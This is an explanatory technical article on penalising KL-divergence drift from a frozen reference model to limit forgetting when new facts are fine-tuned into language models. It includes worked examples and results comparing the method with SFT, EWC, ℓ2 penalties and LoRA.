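# Penalising changes in a language model's outputs to limit forgetting when new knowledge is trained in

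## Knowledge injection, forgetting and the measurement of drift

Knowledge injection means training new facts into a language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than supplying the facts in the prompt. A model trained this way often loses old facts, and sometimes skills and habits of answering too. Researchers call this forgetting. One remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the original model, called the reference model, and run the same text through it and the model being trained. A drift penalty, a term added to the training objective, grows as the outputs or inner states of the two models move apart.

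The problem of forgetting is older than language models. As van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) recount in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990) found that even a little training on new data wiped out much of what simple networks had learned before. This contradicted a 1986 guess by Hinton and colleagues that when a network learns a new task, the many small changes to its weights would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks. Lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting, since a network that forgets one task while learning another can learn both when the training data mix them.

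### How a model learns one fact

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a score, the logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The correct answer to the question "Where is Benedict located?" is Hubbard County. Suppose that only three tokens compete to begin the answer: "Hubbard" with a logit of 0, "Louisiana" with 2 and "Texas" with 1. Softmax gives them probabilities of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, so the model will most likely answer Louisiana. Training uses the cross-entropy loss, which here is the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability, −ln 0.09 = 2.41. The gradient of this loss with respect to each logit is the token's probability minus its target (1 for the correct token,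 0 for the rest), which is −0.91 for "Hubbard", 0.67 for "Louisiana" and 0.24 for "Texas". A training step moves the weights against the gradient, so the logit of "Hubbard" rises and that of "Louisiana" falls faster than that of "Texas". If the logit of "Hubbard" reaches 3 and the others are unchanged, its probability is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does this for every token of every example answer in a dataset. The same weights also produce the logits for questions outside the dataset, such as "Where is Paris located?", so those logits change too, and no term in the loss limits that change.

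### Why train facts in when a prompt can carry them

Language models usually answer questions about a new document more accurately when it is in the prompt than when they have been trained on it. In *Where Should a Document Live*, Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues (2026) compared ways of giving Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, documents it had not seen. Averaged over five question-answering datasets, the model scored 24.9 with no document and 73.6 with the right document in the prompt. It scored 59.8 when all its weights were trained on questions and answers about the document, and 64.5 with the best method that trained only a small set of added weights.

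The argument for storing knowledge in a model's weights is mostly about efficiency. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) notes that knowledge in the prompt "must be re-supplied for every query", and a prompt can hold only so much. Long prompts also slow a model down and take up memory. They can make it less accurate too. *LEAPS* (2026) tested 30 models on inputs of up to 512,000 tokens and found that performance at tracking changing states and learning patterns fell as the input grew. This argument has weakened somewhat, because *You don't need long context* (2026) reports that frontier models lose little or no accuracy when software frequently compacts their context.

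Facts stored in a model's weights take up no prompt space, but they can take up far more storage than the same facts as text. In *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory* (2026), the added weights for one small set of facts occupied 10.4 MiB, while the text occupied 188 bytes. The extra storage is worthwhile when users query a stable body of knowledge many times, when prompt space is scarce, or when the owner of private data would rather not send it with each query.

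*From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) adds an argument about quality, which is that a model cannot natively reason over facts that stay outside its parameters or consolidate them with what it already knows. The Amazon comparison shows little sign of this handicap, at least for questions about a single document. However, retrieval, which finds relevant text and pastes it into the prompt, can lower scores on unrelated questions. In *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025) put retrieved news in front of unrelated test questions and saw scores fall further than under all but one of their training methods. A system that retrieves only when a question calls for it would avoid much of this drop.

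### The experiment that set the problem

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied what happens to old facts when fine-tuning teaches new ones. They first had to establish which facts their model, Google's PaLM 2-S, already knew. Their method, SLiCK, prompts the model with each question ten times, each time after a different random set of four solved examples. For each prompt, the model gives one greedy answer, produced by always taking the most probable token, and 16 sampled answers, drawn at random in proportion to somewhat sharpened probabilities. The pattern of correct answers among the resulting 170 determines the fact's category.

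| Category | Rule | Example | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Greedy answer always correct | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Greedy answer sometimes correct | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Greedy answer never correct, a sampled answer sometimes | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
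| Unknown | No answer ever correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The categories are only estimates of what a model knows, but the Unknown label was mostly accurate. After fine-tuning on other facts, the model answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly.

The team then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts. They tested it on questions absent from the training data, so correct answers had to come from knowledge it already had. When trained only on Unknown facts, the model still answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly if training stopped when accuracy on a development set peaked, after five to ten passes through the data. After 50 passes, when it could reproduce every training answer, it answered only 55.8% correctly. Long training alone does not explain this drop, because a model trained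 only on HighlyKnown facts went from 98.7% to 98.4%.

Unknown facts were also slow to learn, and the damage came as the model learned them. A linear regression captured the pattern:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts fitted / dataset size) − 8.3 × (unknown facts fitted / dataset size)

It explained 86% of the variance. The harm also extended to types of question that were absent from the training data. For example, learning where places are could increase errors about who founded what.

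None of the remedies Gekhman and colleagues offer suits someone who wants the new facts in the model. Early stopping works because it ends training when the model has fitted few of the Unknown facts. Filtering those facts out, or relabelling them "I don't know", prevents the damage by not teaching them.

The study used one model and short factual answers. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, have since reproduced the effect in open models with 8,000 unknown facts. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, looked for it in open-ended answers. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on instruction data, varying only the share of factual claims it already knew, and then asked it for 500 short biographies. The factuality score fell from 69.9 when all the claims were known to 38.7 when half were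 and 38.4 when none were. Much of that drop comes from refusals, which the score counts as fully correct. The model trained only on known claims declined to write 214 of the biographies, while the one trained on half-known claims declined 13. Among claims in the biographies the models did write, the supported share still fell, from 51.8% to 39.5% and 39.1%. The effect is therefore smaller than the factuality score suggests, and nearly all of it was present when half the training claims were unknown.

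### Lost facts, lost skills and changed behaviour

People use "forgetting" for at least three things, and a training run can cause one without the others.

Gekhman and colleagues measured the loss of facts a model already knew. The usual test is to count how many facts the model still gets right after training, using facts that it answered correctly beforehand and that are absent from the training data. A model can also apply a newly learned fact in unrelated contexts, which *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* calls priming.

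The loss of general skills shows up in mathematics, coding or instruction following. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) measures it as the reference model's average score on a set of general benchmarks minus the trained model's average. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), ordinary SFT lowered general scores by 33.2 percentage points on average.

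Further training can also change a model's default behaviour, such as how long its answers are and what it refuses. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) measured this behaviour, along with knowledge, skills and instruction following, in seven models before and after further training on legal and medical data. SFT on the legal data lowered the Gemma models' score for knowledge and skills by 11.3%, mainly because of losses in mathematics and code, and the Llama models' instruction following by 13.5%. Default behaviour changed more. Answers from both families became over a third less verbose, and the Gemma models' willingness to attempt underspecified tasks fell by 54.9%. Not all of this change is damage, since shorter answers are not always worse.

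A test of one ability can miss losses in others. An 80-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on legal data gained 0.4% on a standard knowledge benchmark while its scores in languages other than English dropped by 16.4%.

A wrong answer does not prove that a model has lost the knowledge. Jiang and colleagues (2024), as cited in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025), attributed falling scores after fine-tuning mainly to a lost ability to follow instructions. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which small models learned sequences from an artificial grammar and then trained on sequences from the same grammar with some rules deleted. The old behaviour disappeared quickly, but the internal representations that supported it deteriorated only after much longer training.

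### Retaining against learning

A low forgetting score means little unless the model also learned the new facts, because a model can avoid forgetting by learning nothing. Van de Ven and colleagues call this tension between learning new information and retaining the old the stability-plasticity dilemma, a long-standing term in the field.

The trade-off between learning and forgetting is quite severe for facts, because one exposure to a sentence is rarely enough to teach them. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models trained on a bare statement of an invented fact could recite it but did much worse at using it. Training on varied restatements shrank that gap from 27.4 points to 5.4. Abonizio and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on 117 news articles and up to 40 reworded versions of each. The model could generally answer more questions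 about the news when it was trained on more rewordings. Its average score on seven unrelated datasets rose slightly at first, perhaps because of how those tests score answers, then tended to fall as the amount of training text grew.

The standard remedies work on different parts of the process:

- Replay mixes old data, or text resembling it, into the new training data.
- LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them, the product of two thin matrices whose shared dimension, the rank, limits what the correction can express.
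- An ℓ2 penalty adds to the loss the squared distance between the current weights and their earlier values.
- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) does the same but charges more for moving weights that mattered to earlier tasks, as estimated from the Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight.

None of them removes the tension between learning and forgetting. Thede and colleagues found that raising LoRA's rank increased both legal performance and forgetting, while lowering it reduced both. ℓ2 and EWC face a further difficulty. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that the relation between a network's weights and its behaviour is so complex that it is very hard to estimate which weights matter. Penalising changes in the outputs on a chosen set of inputs avoids that estimate, but requires a measure of how far two sets of outputs differ.

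### Measuring how far a model has moved

The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same tokens,

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so the order matters. Forward KL puts the reference model first, KL(reference‖trained), and reverse KL puts the trained model first. Suppose both copies of a model read "Where is Paris located?" and only three tokens are possible:

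| Token | Reference | Trained | Forward KL term | Reverse KL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.529 | −0.294 |
| Italy | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Greece | 0.02 | 0.42 | −0.061 | 1.279 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.468 | 0.985 |

Both totals measure the same drift, but reverse KL is about twice as large. Reverse KL weights each token by the trained model's probability, so "Greece", which was very unlikely under the reference model, adds a lot to the total. Forward KL weights each token by the reference model's probability, so it mainly measures the drop in the probability of "France". If that probability had fallen towards zero, forward KL would have grown without limit. "France" is still the most probable answer, so a test that scores only greedy answers would show no forgetting.

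Drift can also be measured inside the network. At each layer a model computes a vector for every token, its hidden representation, and the same text gives slightly different vectors before and after training. Cosine distance compares their directions:

d(h, h′) = 1 − (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

The cosine distance between the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 1 − 24/(5 × 5), or 0.04, because their dot product is 24 and each has length 5. Vectors pointing the same way are at distance 0, and perpendicular ones are at distance 1. The distance doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so doubling every number in one of them has no effect. Later layers respond to some directions far more than to others, so the same cosine distance can accompany a changed answer or no visible change.

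## The penalty on output drift and its effect on one prediction

The simplest drift penalty adds the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities to the training loss:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ · KL(reference‖trained)

Here θ denotes the weights being trained, L_task is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the new answers, and the penalty weight λ controls how strongly the loss penalises drift. The penalty uses forward KL, as Kaplan and colleagues did. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Riemer, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) uses reverse KL.

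One training step goes like this:

1. The model in training reads a batch of questions and answers and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability at each position. The cross-entropy on the answer tokens is the task loss.
2. The reference model reads the same text. Both models see the correct answer up to each position, so their predictions line up token by token.
3. The training code computes the KL divergence at each position, averages over positions and multiplies by λ.
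4. It adds this penalty to the task loss, computes the gradient for the trained model's weights and updates them once. The reference model does not change.

Write p for the trained model's probability of a token, q for the reference model's, and y for the token's target of 1 or 0. Forward KL adds λ(p − q) to the task loss's gradient of p − y, so the gradient with respect to the token's logit becomes

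(p − y) + λ(p − q)

If the reference model is a copy of the model at the start of training, p equals q in the first step and the penalty has no effect. It takes effect only after training on the new answers has changed the model, and it acts most strongly on the tokens whose probabilities have changed most.

### From speech recognition to language models

The method is older than large language models. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2013), in *KL-Divergence Regularized Deep Neural Network Adaptation For Improved Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, used it to adapt a speech recogniser to small datasets. They kept the adapted model's predictions close to the original's, which reduced errors by 2% to 30% compared with an already strong recogniser.

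Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained small networks to match the output probabilities of large ones, a method they called distillation. They argued that the probabilities a network gives to wrong answers reflect much of what it has learned. A network is unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, for example, but far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. In one experiment they removed every handwritten 3 from the images used to train the small network. After they corrected one number, the network's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test set. Training a network to match probabilities on some inputs can therefore teach it a good deal about others.

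In *Learning without Forgetting*, Li and Hoiem (2016) used distillation to limit forgetting when training an image classifier on new categories without its original training images. They first ran the original network on each new image and recorded its probabilities for the old categories. Next they added an output layer for the new categories and trained that layer alone. Finally they trained the whole network to predict the new labels and reproduce the recorded probabilities, with the penalty weight λ set to 1 in most experiments.

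In one test, a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, learned to tell bird species apart. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell by 2.3 percentage points with the penalty and 6.1 with ordinary fine-tuning. Its accuracy on the birds was also slightly higher with the penalty (57.7% against 57.0%). The penalty helped less when the new images were handwritten digits, which look very different from ImageNet photographs. In that test, accuracy on ImageNet fell by 7.3 points with the penalty and 10.1 without it. Other measures of the difference in outputs worked about as well as the distillation loss. An ℓ2 penalty on the weights worked less well, which Li and Hoiem explain by noting that many small changes in weights can add up to a big change in outputs.

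Their image classifier had separate output layers for the old and new categories, so it could label a photograph as an albatross on one layer and leave its old probabilities unchanged on the other. A language model lacks this separation because it has a single distribution over next tokens. When the penalty applies to the token that begins a new answer, the task loss raises that token's probability while the penalty holds the same distribution close to its old values.

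Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, uses a close relative of this loss. The model writes answers, a second model, the reward model, scores them, and training raises the expected score minus β · KL(trained‖reference), where β sets the strength of the penalty, as λ does in this loss. According to Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most implementations still used such a penalty in 2026. Its purpose in RLHF is somewhat different. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) gives several reasons for it, including to keep the model from producing text that the reward model cannot score reliably. RLHF also compares the two models on text the trained model has just written, whereas Kaplan and colleagues compare them on fixed training examples.

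In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out that without the penalty, the best possible policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, even if the scores are perfect. Fine-tuning on one answer per question has the same tendency, because the cross-entropy loss reaches zero only when the answer has probability 1.

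### A new answer under forward KL

To see what the penalty does to a single prediction, suppose that training can set the probabilities at one position to any values it likes. (A real model cannot, because the same weights produce all its predictions.) The parts of the loss that depend on p are

−Σᵢ (yᵢ + λqᵢ) ln pᵢ

This is a cross-entropy with weights yᵢ + λqᵢ, which add up to 1 + λ. A cross-entropy is lowest when the probabilities are proportional to the weights, so the optimum is

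p = (y + λq) / (1 + λ)

Yu and colleagues had already noted that the penalty amounts to training on a different target, and *Speaker Adaptation for Attention-Based End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2019) makes the same point for a model that predicts its output token by token. *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) observes that if the reference model gave every token the same probability, the result would be label smoothing, a common guard against overconfidence. At λ = 3, the optimum is the same as if a quarter of the training examples for this question had the new answer and three quarters had answers sampled from the reference model.

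Take Bergadena, a town that Kaplan and colleagues invented and placed in Greece. Suppose that only three answers are possible and that the reference model, which has never heard of the place, gives Italy 0.6, Spain 0.3 and Greece 0.1. The optimum under each direction of KL is as follows:

| Answer | Reference | Forward, λ = 1 | Forward, λ = 3 | Reverse, λ = 1 | Reverse, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
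| Italy | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.450 | 0.349 | 0.484 |
| Spain | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.175 | 0.242 |
| Greece | 0.100 | 0.550 | 0.325 | 0.476 | 0.273 |

With forward KL at λ = 1, Greece becomes the most probable answer. At λ = 3, its probability rises only to 0.325 and Italy remains more probable at 0.45, so by the usual test the model has not learned the fact. Further passes through the data would not raise Greece's probability, because 0.325 is the optimum at this λ.

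With forward KL, the new answer always has a probability of at least 1/(1 + λ), however small its probability under the reference model. When λ is 1 or below, the new answer gets at least half of the probability and is the most likely answer. When λ is above 1, it is the most likely only if its probability under the reference model is within 1/λ of the favourite's. In the example, Italy leads Greece by 0.5 under the reference model, so Greece becomes the most likely answer only if λ is below 2. If the reference model had given Italy nearly all of the probability, that limit would be close to 1.

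Making the correct answer the most probable one is a fairly weak form of learning. At λ = 1, a model that samples its answers would still place Bergadena in Italy or Spain 45% of the time. Sampling gets longer answers right less often. If each of three tokens has a probability of 0.5, the model samples the complete answer only one time in eight, although greedy decoding would produce it every time.

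### A new answer under reverse KL

With reverse KL the loss at one position is −ln p + λ · KL(trained‖reference), where p and q now stand for the probabilities of the new answer alone. Whatever probability is left for the other tokens, KL is lowest when they share it in the reference model's proportions. That leaves only p to choose. Setting the derivative to zero gives

logit(p) = logit(q) + 1/(λp)

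where logit(p) means ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. The unknown p appears on both sides, so one has to solve the equation numerically.

Both directions of KL preserve the ratios among the other tokens' probabilities, so Italy is twice as likely as Spain in every column of the table. Forward KL does this by multiplying both probabilities by the same factor, λ/(1 + λ). This is desirable for a new fact, since the model has learned nothing about whether Italy is a better guess than Spain. It is less desirable when training is meant to correct a mistake, because the old wrong answer remains the second most likely.

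The two directions differ more when the new answer starts out very unlikely, as the answer to an unknown question often does. Suppose that its probability under the reference model is 0.001:

| λ | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

Reverse KL allows a larger change than forward KL at λ = 0.1 and a smaller one at λ = 1. Forward KL grows without limit as the other tokens lose their probability, so even a small λ keeps the new answer's probability well below 1. Reverse KL has an upper limit here. Moving all the probability to a token that had 0.001 gives a reverse KL of ln 1000, or 6.9, so the weighted penalty is only 0.69 at λ = 0.1 but 6.9 at λ = 1.

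The same penalty weight also has a different effect in RLHF. Korbak and colleagues give the optimum there as the reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the penalty weight, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If the reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, then logit(p) = logit(q) + 1/β. At β = 1, the answer that began at 0.001 reaches only 0.003, against 0.18 in fine-tuning with λ = 1. Cross-entropy raises the probability of an unlikely answer much more than a fixed reward does because 1/(λp) is larger when p is small.

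RLHF code often estimates reverse KL from the generated token alone, as ln p − ln q, where p and q are the probabilities the trained and original models give that token. This is right on average because the trained model sampled the token. It fails in fine-tuning on a fixed answer, which the model did not sample. The loss becomes −ln p + λ(ln p − ln q), or −(1 − λ) ln p plus a constant. For λ below 1, that is ordinary fine-tuning with a smaller step and no protection against drift, and for λ above 1 it trains the model away from the answer. A drift penalty on fixed text therefore has to sum over the whole vocabulary.

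### Temperature and averaging

Many versions of the penalty divide both models' logits by a temperature, τ, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the distributions, and one below 1 sharpens them. The reference model's probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at τ = 2, and 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at τ = 0.5. A high temperature therefore makes the penalty more sensitive to changes in the probabilities of unlikely tokens, while a low one concentrates it on the most likely ones.

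Temperature also changes the size of the gradient. Hinton and colleagues show that the gradient with respect to each logit is the difference between the two flattened probabilities, divided by τ. At high temperatures that difference also shrinks in proportion to 1/τ, so the gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/τ². They therefore multiply the distillation loss by τ² to keep the relative weight of the two losses stable when the temperature changes. Kaplan and colleagues do the same.

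*REDistill* (2026) spells out that the τ² correction assumes logits that centre on zero and are small compared with the temperature. These assumptions fit a language model poorly at τ = 0.5, the setting Kaplan and colleagues chose. With the correction, the penalty's gradient on any one logit cannot exceed λτ in size, so the limit is half as large at τ = 0.5 as at τ = 1. In the Bergadena example with forward KL and λ = 1, the optimal probability for Greece is 0.61 at τ = 0.5, 0.55 at τ = 1 and 0.53 at τ = 2. The penalty also preserves the ratios among the other tokens exactly only at τ = 1. Italy ends up 3.3 times as likely as Spain at τ = 0.5 and 1.7 times as likely at τ = 2.

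How the penalty is averaged over tokens can matter more than temperature. If a question has seven tokens and its answer three, the task loss might be an average over the three answer tokens. If the penalty is averaged over the same three tokens, λ has the same effect as above. If it is averaged over all ten, each answer token counts for a tenth of the penalty but a third of the task loss, so λ = 1 acts on the answer like λ = 0.3. If the code sums the penalty over tokens instead, λ = 1 acts like λ = 3. For a first answer token with the probabilities in the Bergadena example, Greece would get 0.79 with the ten-token average, 0.55 with the three-token average and 0.325 with the sum. With the sum, the model would not learn the fact. RLHF usually sums the penalty over tokens. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common arrangement, in which the reward is given once at the end of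 an answer and the KL penalty at every token, so longer answers can accumulate a larger penalty. Values of λ from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when the formulas look the same.

### The link to penalties on weights

EWC charges for moving weights, while a drift penalty charges for changing probabilities. For very small changes, the two are close to the same thing. Let Δθ be the change in the weights, and expand the KL divergence as a Taylor series around Δθ = 0. The constant term is zero, because identical models have no drift. The linear term is zero as well, because KL is never negative and so has its minimum, where the slope is flat, at Δθ = 0. The first term left is the quadratic one:

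KL ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

F is the Fisher information matrix, with a row and a column for every weight. *FAdam* (2024) works through this expansion for forward KL. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) gives the same result for reverse KL, with an error that shrinks as the cube of the change in the weights, so the choice between forward and reverse KL stops mattering when the changes are small.

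The EWC loss, as *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) writes it, is

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ* is the old value of weight i and Fᵢ is the matching entry on the diagonal of F. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), which introduced the method, compares the penalty to a spring that anchors each weight to its old value. EWC is thus a drift penalty with two simplifications: it replaces KL with the quadratic term and then throws away everything in F except the diagonal.

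EWC has to drop the off-diagonal entries of F, because the full matrix for a model with 8 billion weights has 64 quintillion entries. Without them, EWC can't account for how changes to different weights combine. If a logit is the sum of two weights, raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the output unchanged, but EWC still penalises both changes. Raising both weights by 1 increases the logit by 2, yet the EWC penalty is the same. A penalty on output changes is zero in the first case and positive in the second, and it doesn't require building F.

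The quadratic approximation fails for large changes, and learning a new fact greatly changes the prediction at the token that teaches it. If an answer has a reference probability of 0.001 and its logit rises by 0.1, the approximation gives a KL of 0.0000050, close to the exact values of 0.0000052 (forward) and 0.0000053 (reverse). If the logit rises by 10, which brings the probability to 0.96, the approximation gives 0.05, but the exact values are 3.13 and 6.43, more than sixty times as large.

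The two penalties are also usually computed on different data. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* estimates Fᵢ from squared gradients on a sample of the old task's training data, and 200 images were enough for its small image classifiers. The makers of a language model rarely publish its original training text, so outsiders need a substitute. Squared gradients computed from the labels in the data are also only a stand-in for the Fisher information. The two are equal if the model's predictions match the distribution of the labels, as *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) shows.

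These arguments favour penalising changes in outputs, but the early evidence was less clear. In *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past*, Pan, Swaroop and colleagues (2020) argue that the exact weights hardly matter, because different weights can produce the same function. But they report that earlier output penalties had not consistently beaten weight penalties, and suspect this was because of how those methods chose their inputs or enforced the penalty. Their own method penalises changes in the outputs for a few examples near the boundary between categories, where a small shift is most likely to alter the answer.

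### The reference model as a prior

The penalty also has a Bayesian interpretation. Riemer and colleagues treat exp(−λ · KL) as a prior, which describes how plausible each possible model is before seeing the new data. The reference model is the most plausible, and plausibility falls exponentially with drift. Minimising the loss then finds the most probable model given the prior and the new examples. For small changes, the quadratic approximation turns this prior into a bell curve over the weights, wide in directions that barely affect the outputs and narrow in those that affect them strongly. EWC starts from a similar bell curve, which represents the information about the weights gained from the old task. Korbak and colleagues interpret RLHF similarly, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

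I would not lean on this reading too heavily when choosing λ.

The training loss adds the penalty to every example, so repeating "Bergadena is in Greece" a thousand times also adds the penalty a thousand times, and at λ = 3 the model still gives Italy the highest probability. A true prior would count only once, so enough evidence would always outweigh it.

### What the penalty costs

Riemer and colleagues put the compute for training with the penalty at 1.5 times that of ordinary full fine-tuning. An ordinary training step has a forward pass, which produces the predictions, and a backward pass, which produces the gradients. The reference model adds a forward pass but no backward pass. The ratio is 1.5 if the two kinds of pass take the same amount of compute. On the more common assumption that a backward pass takes twice as much as a forward pass, the ratio is about 1.33.

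Li and Hoiem avoided most of this extra computation by recording the old network's outputs once, before training, and their method was only slightly slower than fine-tuning. Storing outputs is less practical for a language model. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, the full distributions for a million tokens of text would fill 300 gigabytes. Running the reference model again at each step is usually easier.

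In full fine-tuning, the reference model also takes up memory, about 16 gigabytes for 8 billion weights at two bytes each. LoRA removes nearly all of this, because the frozen original weights can serve as the reference model. The training code switches LoRA's small correction off to get the reference model's predictions and on to get the trained model's. LoRA seems unlikely to save much computation on the extra forward pass, although Riemer and colleagues suggest it does. The correction changes the output of the first layer it touches, so every later layer receives different inputs and has to run twice. Most of the memory saving remains if the reference model is a snapshot from partway through training, since the code then has to store only a second copy of the small correction.

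## A controlled test: teaching 8,000 unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues could preserve a model's old facts only by preventing it from learning new ones. Kaplan and colleagues recreated that experiment to test whether a drift penalty lets a model learn the new facts without forgetting the old ones.

The questions come from EntityQuestions, a dataset of short questions made from facts in Wikidata. Kaplan and colleagues kept four kinds: the country a place is in, the capital of a state, the language of a creative work and the country a work comes from. They sorted the facts with SLiCK, this time prompting the model 20 times per question with three solved examples each time. They trained only on the two extremes, HighlyKnown and Unknown:

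| Set | Contents | In the training data? | What accuracy on it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known facts | 8,000 HighlyKnown facts | Yes | Whether the model has learned the answer format |
| New facts | 8,000 Unknown facts | Yes | How much new knowledge it has taken in |
| Held-out known facts | HighlyKnown facts of the same four kinds | No | How much old knowledge it has kept |

The known facts are included to teach the model the format, a question followed by its answer with no other text. The score on new facts measures only recall, because the test repeats the questions used in training.

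The main experiments used Qwen 2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. Training with the penalty had two stages. The model first trained on only the known facts for one epoch (a single pass through the data). A frozen copy of the model then served as the reference model, while the original trained on all 16,000 facts with the forward KL penalty added to the loss. The penalty weight λ was 1 and the temperature τ was 0.5.

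A penalty with these settings should not stop the model from learning. With the τ² correction, the gradient on a token's logit is

(p − y) + λτ(p_τ − q_τ)

where p_τ and q_τ are the trained and reference models' probabilities at temperature τ. Suppose that the new answer and the reference model's favourite are tied in the trained model. When one token's gradient is subtracted from the other's, the p terms cancel. The task loss then outweighs the penalty if the favourite's lead over the new answer, in the reference model's probabilities at temperature τ, is less than 1/(λτ). At λ = 1 and τ = 0.5 this limit is 2, and a lead can never exceed 1. A model that could set each prediction freely would therefore always rank the new answer first, provided the code averages both losses over the same tokens.

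### Old facts kept and new facts learned

Under ordinary SFT, the model learned the format in the first epoch or two, and its accuracy on held-out known facts peaked at about 93%. That accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points as the model began to learn the new facts, then levelled off once it had learned them. A model trained only on the known facts ended at 95.8%, so the format and the long training did not cause the drop.

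With the penalty, the model learned new facts about as fast as with SFT and ended with 90.8% of the held-out facts correct, against 78.0% for SFT. It got slightly fewer of the new facts right, 93.4% against 94.6%, a difference of about 100 out of 8,000. The development data contained about 1,650 HighlyKnown questions. If the held-out set includes them all, the sampling error on each score is one percentage point or less, far below the 12.8-point gap between the held-out scores.

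The share of forgetting the penalty prevented depends on the baseline. The penalty reduced forgetting from 15 points to 2 when measured from the peak of 93%, and from 17.8 points to 5.0, a 72% reduction, when measured against the model that saw no new facts.

The larger models showed the same pattern. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B fell to about 85% on held-out known facts under SFT but stayed near 95% with the penalty. They scored 95% to 97% when trained on known facts alone. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the small remaining loss comes from adapting to the question format. That seems unlikely, since the models trained only on known facts adapted to the same format.

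### Penalties on the weights

Kaplan and colleagues also tried several methods that restrict the weights rather than the outputs. The table gives each at its best setting, with the drift penalty at its default:

| Method | Held-out known facts | New facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 0.780 | 0.946 |
| Weight decay, which shrinks all weights towards zero | 0.804 | 0.909 |
| ℓ2 penalty towards a snapshot | 0.809 | 0.949 |
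| EWC | 0.826 | 0.948 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.834 | 0.948 |
| Drift penalty | 0.908 | 0.934 |

LoRA, the best of the alternatives, recovered 5.4 points of held-out accuracy, less than half as much as the drift penalty. Raising EWC's penalty weight to 100,000 improved retention but severely hurt learning. Held-out accuracy rose to 0.869, still below the drift penalty's 0.908, while accuracy on the new facts fell to 0.444. Training failed completely with weight decay at the highest strength tested.

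Kaplan and colleagues did not test EWC quite as its inventors designed it. Without the pretraining text, they had to estimate each weight's importance from a sample of the 8,000 known facts. They also tried fairly few settings for the other methods. For LoRA they tried only ranks 16 and 64, and the higher rank led to less forgetting (0.834 against 0.814), the opposite of what Thede and colleagues found on legal data. For ℓ2 they used one strength, chosen so that its gradient matched the drift penalty's in size. Better tuning might narrow the gap, but in related runs on invented place names a stronger ℓ2 penalty reduced forgetting only by impairing learning, as EWC did here.

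All of these runs included a form of replay, because half of the training data was facts the model already knew well, of the same four kinds as the held-out facts. The model still forgot with SFT. Kaplan and colleagues don't report how well the penalty works when the training data contains only new facts, as it would for someone who has just a new document to train on.

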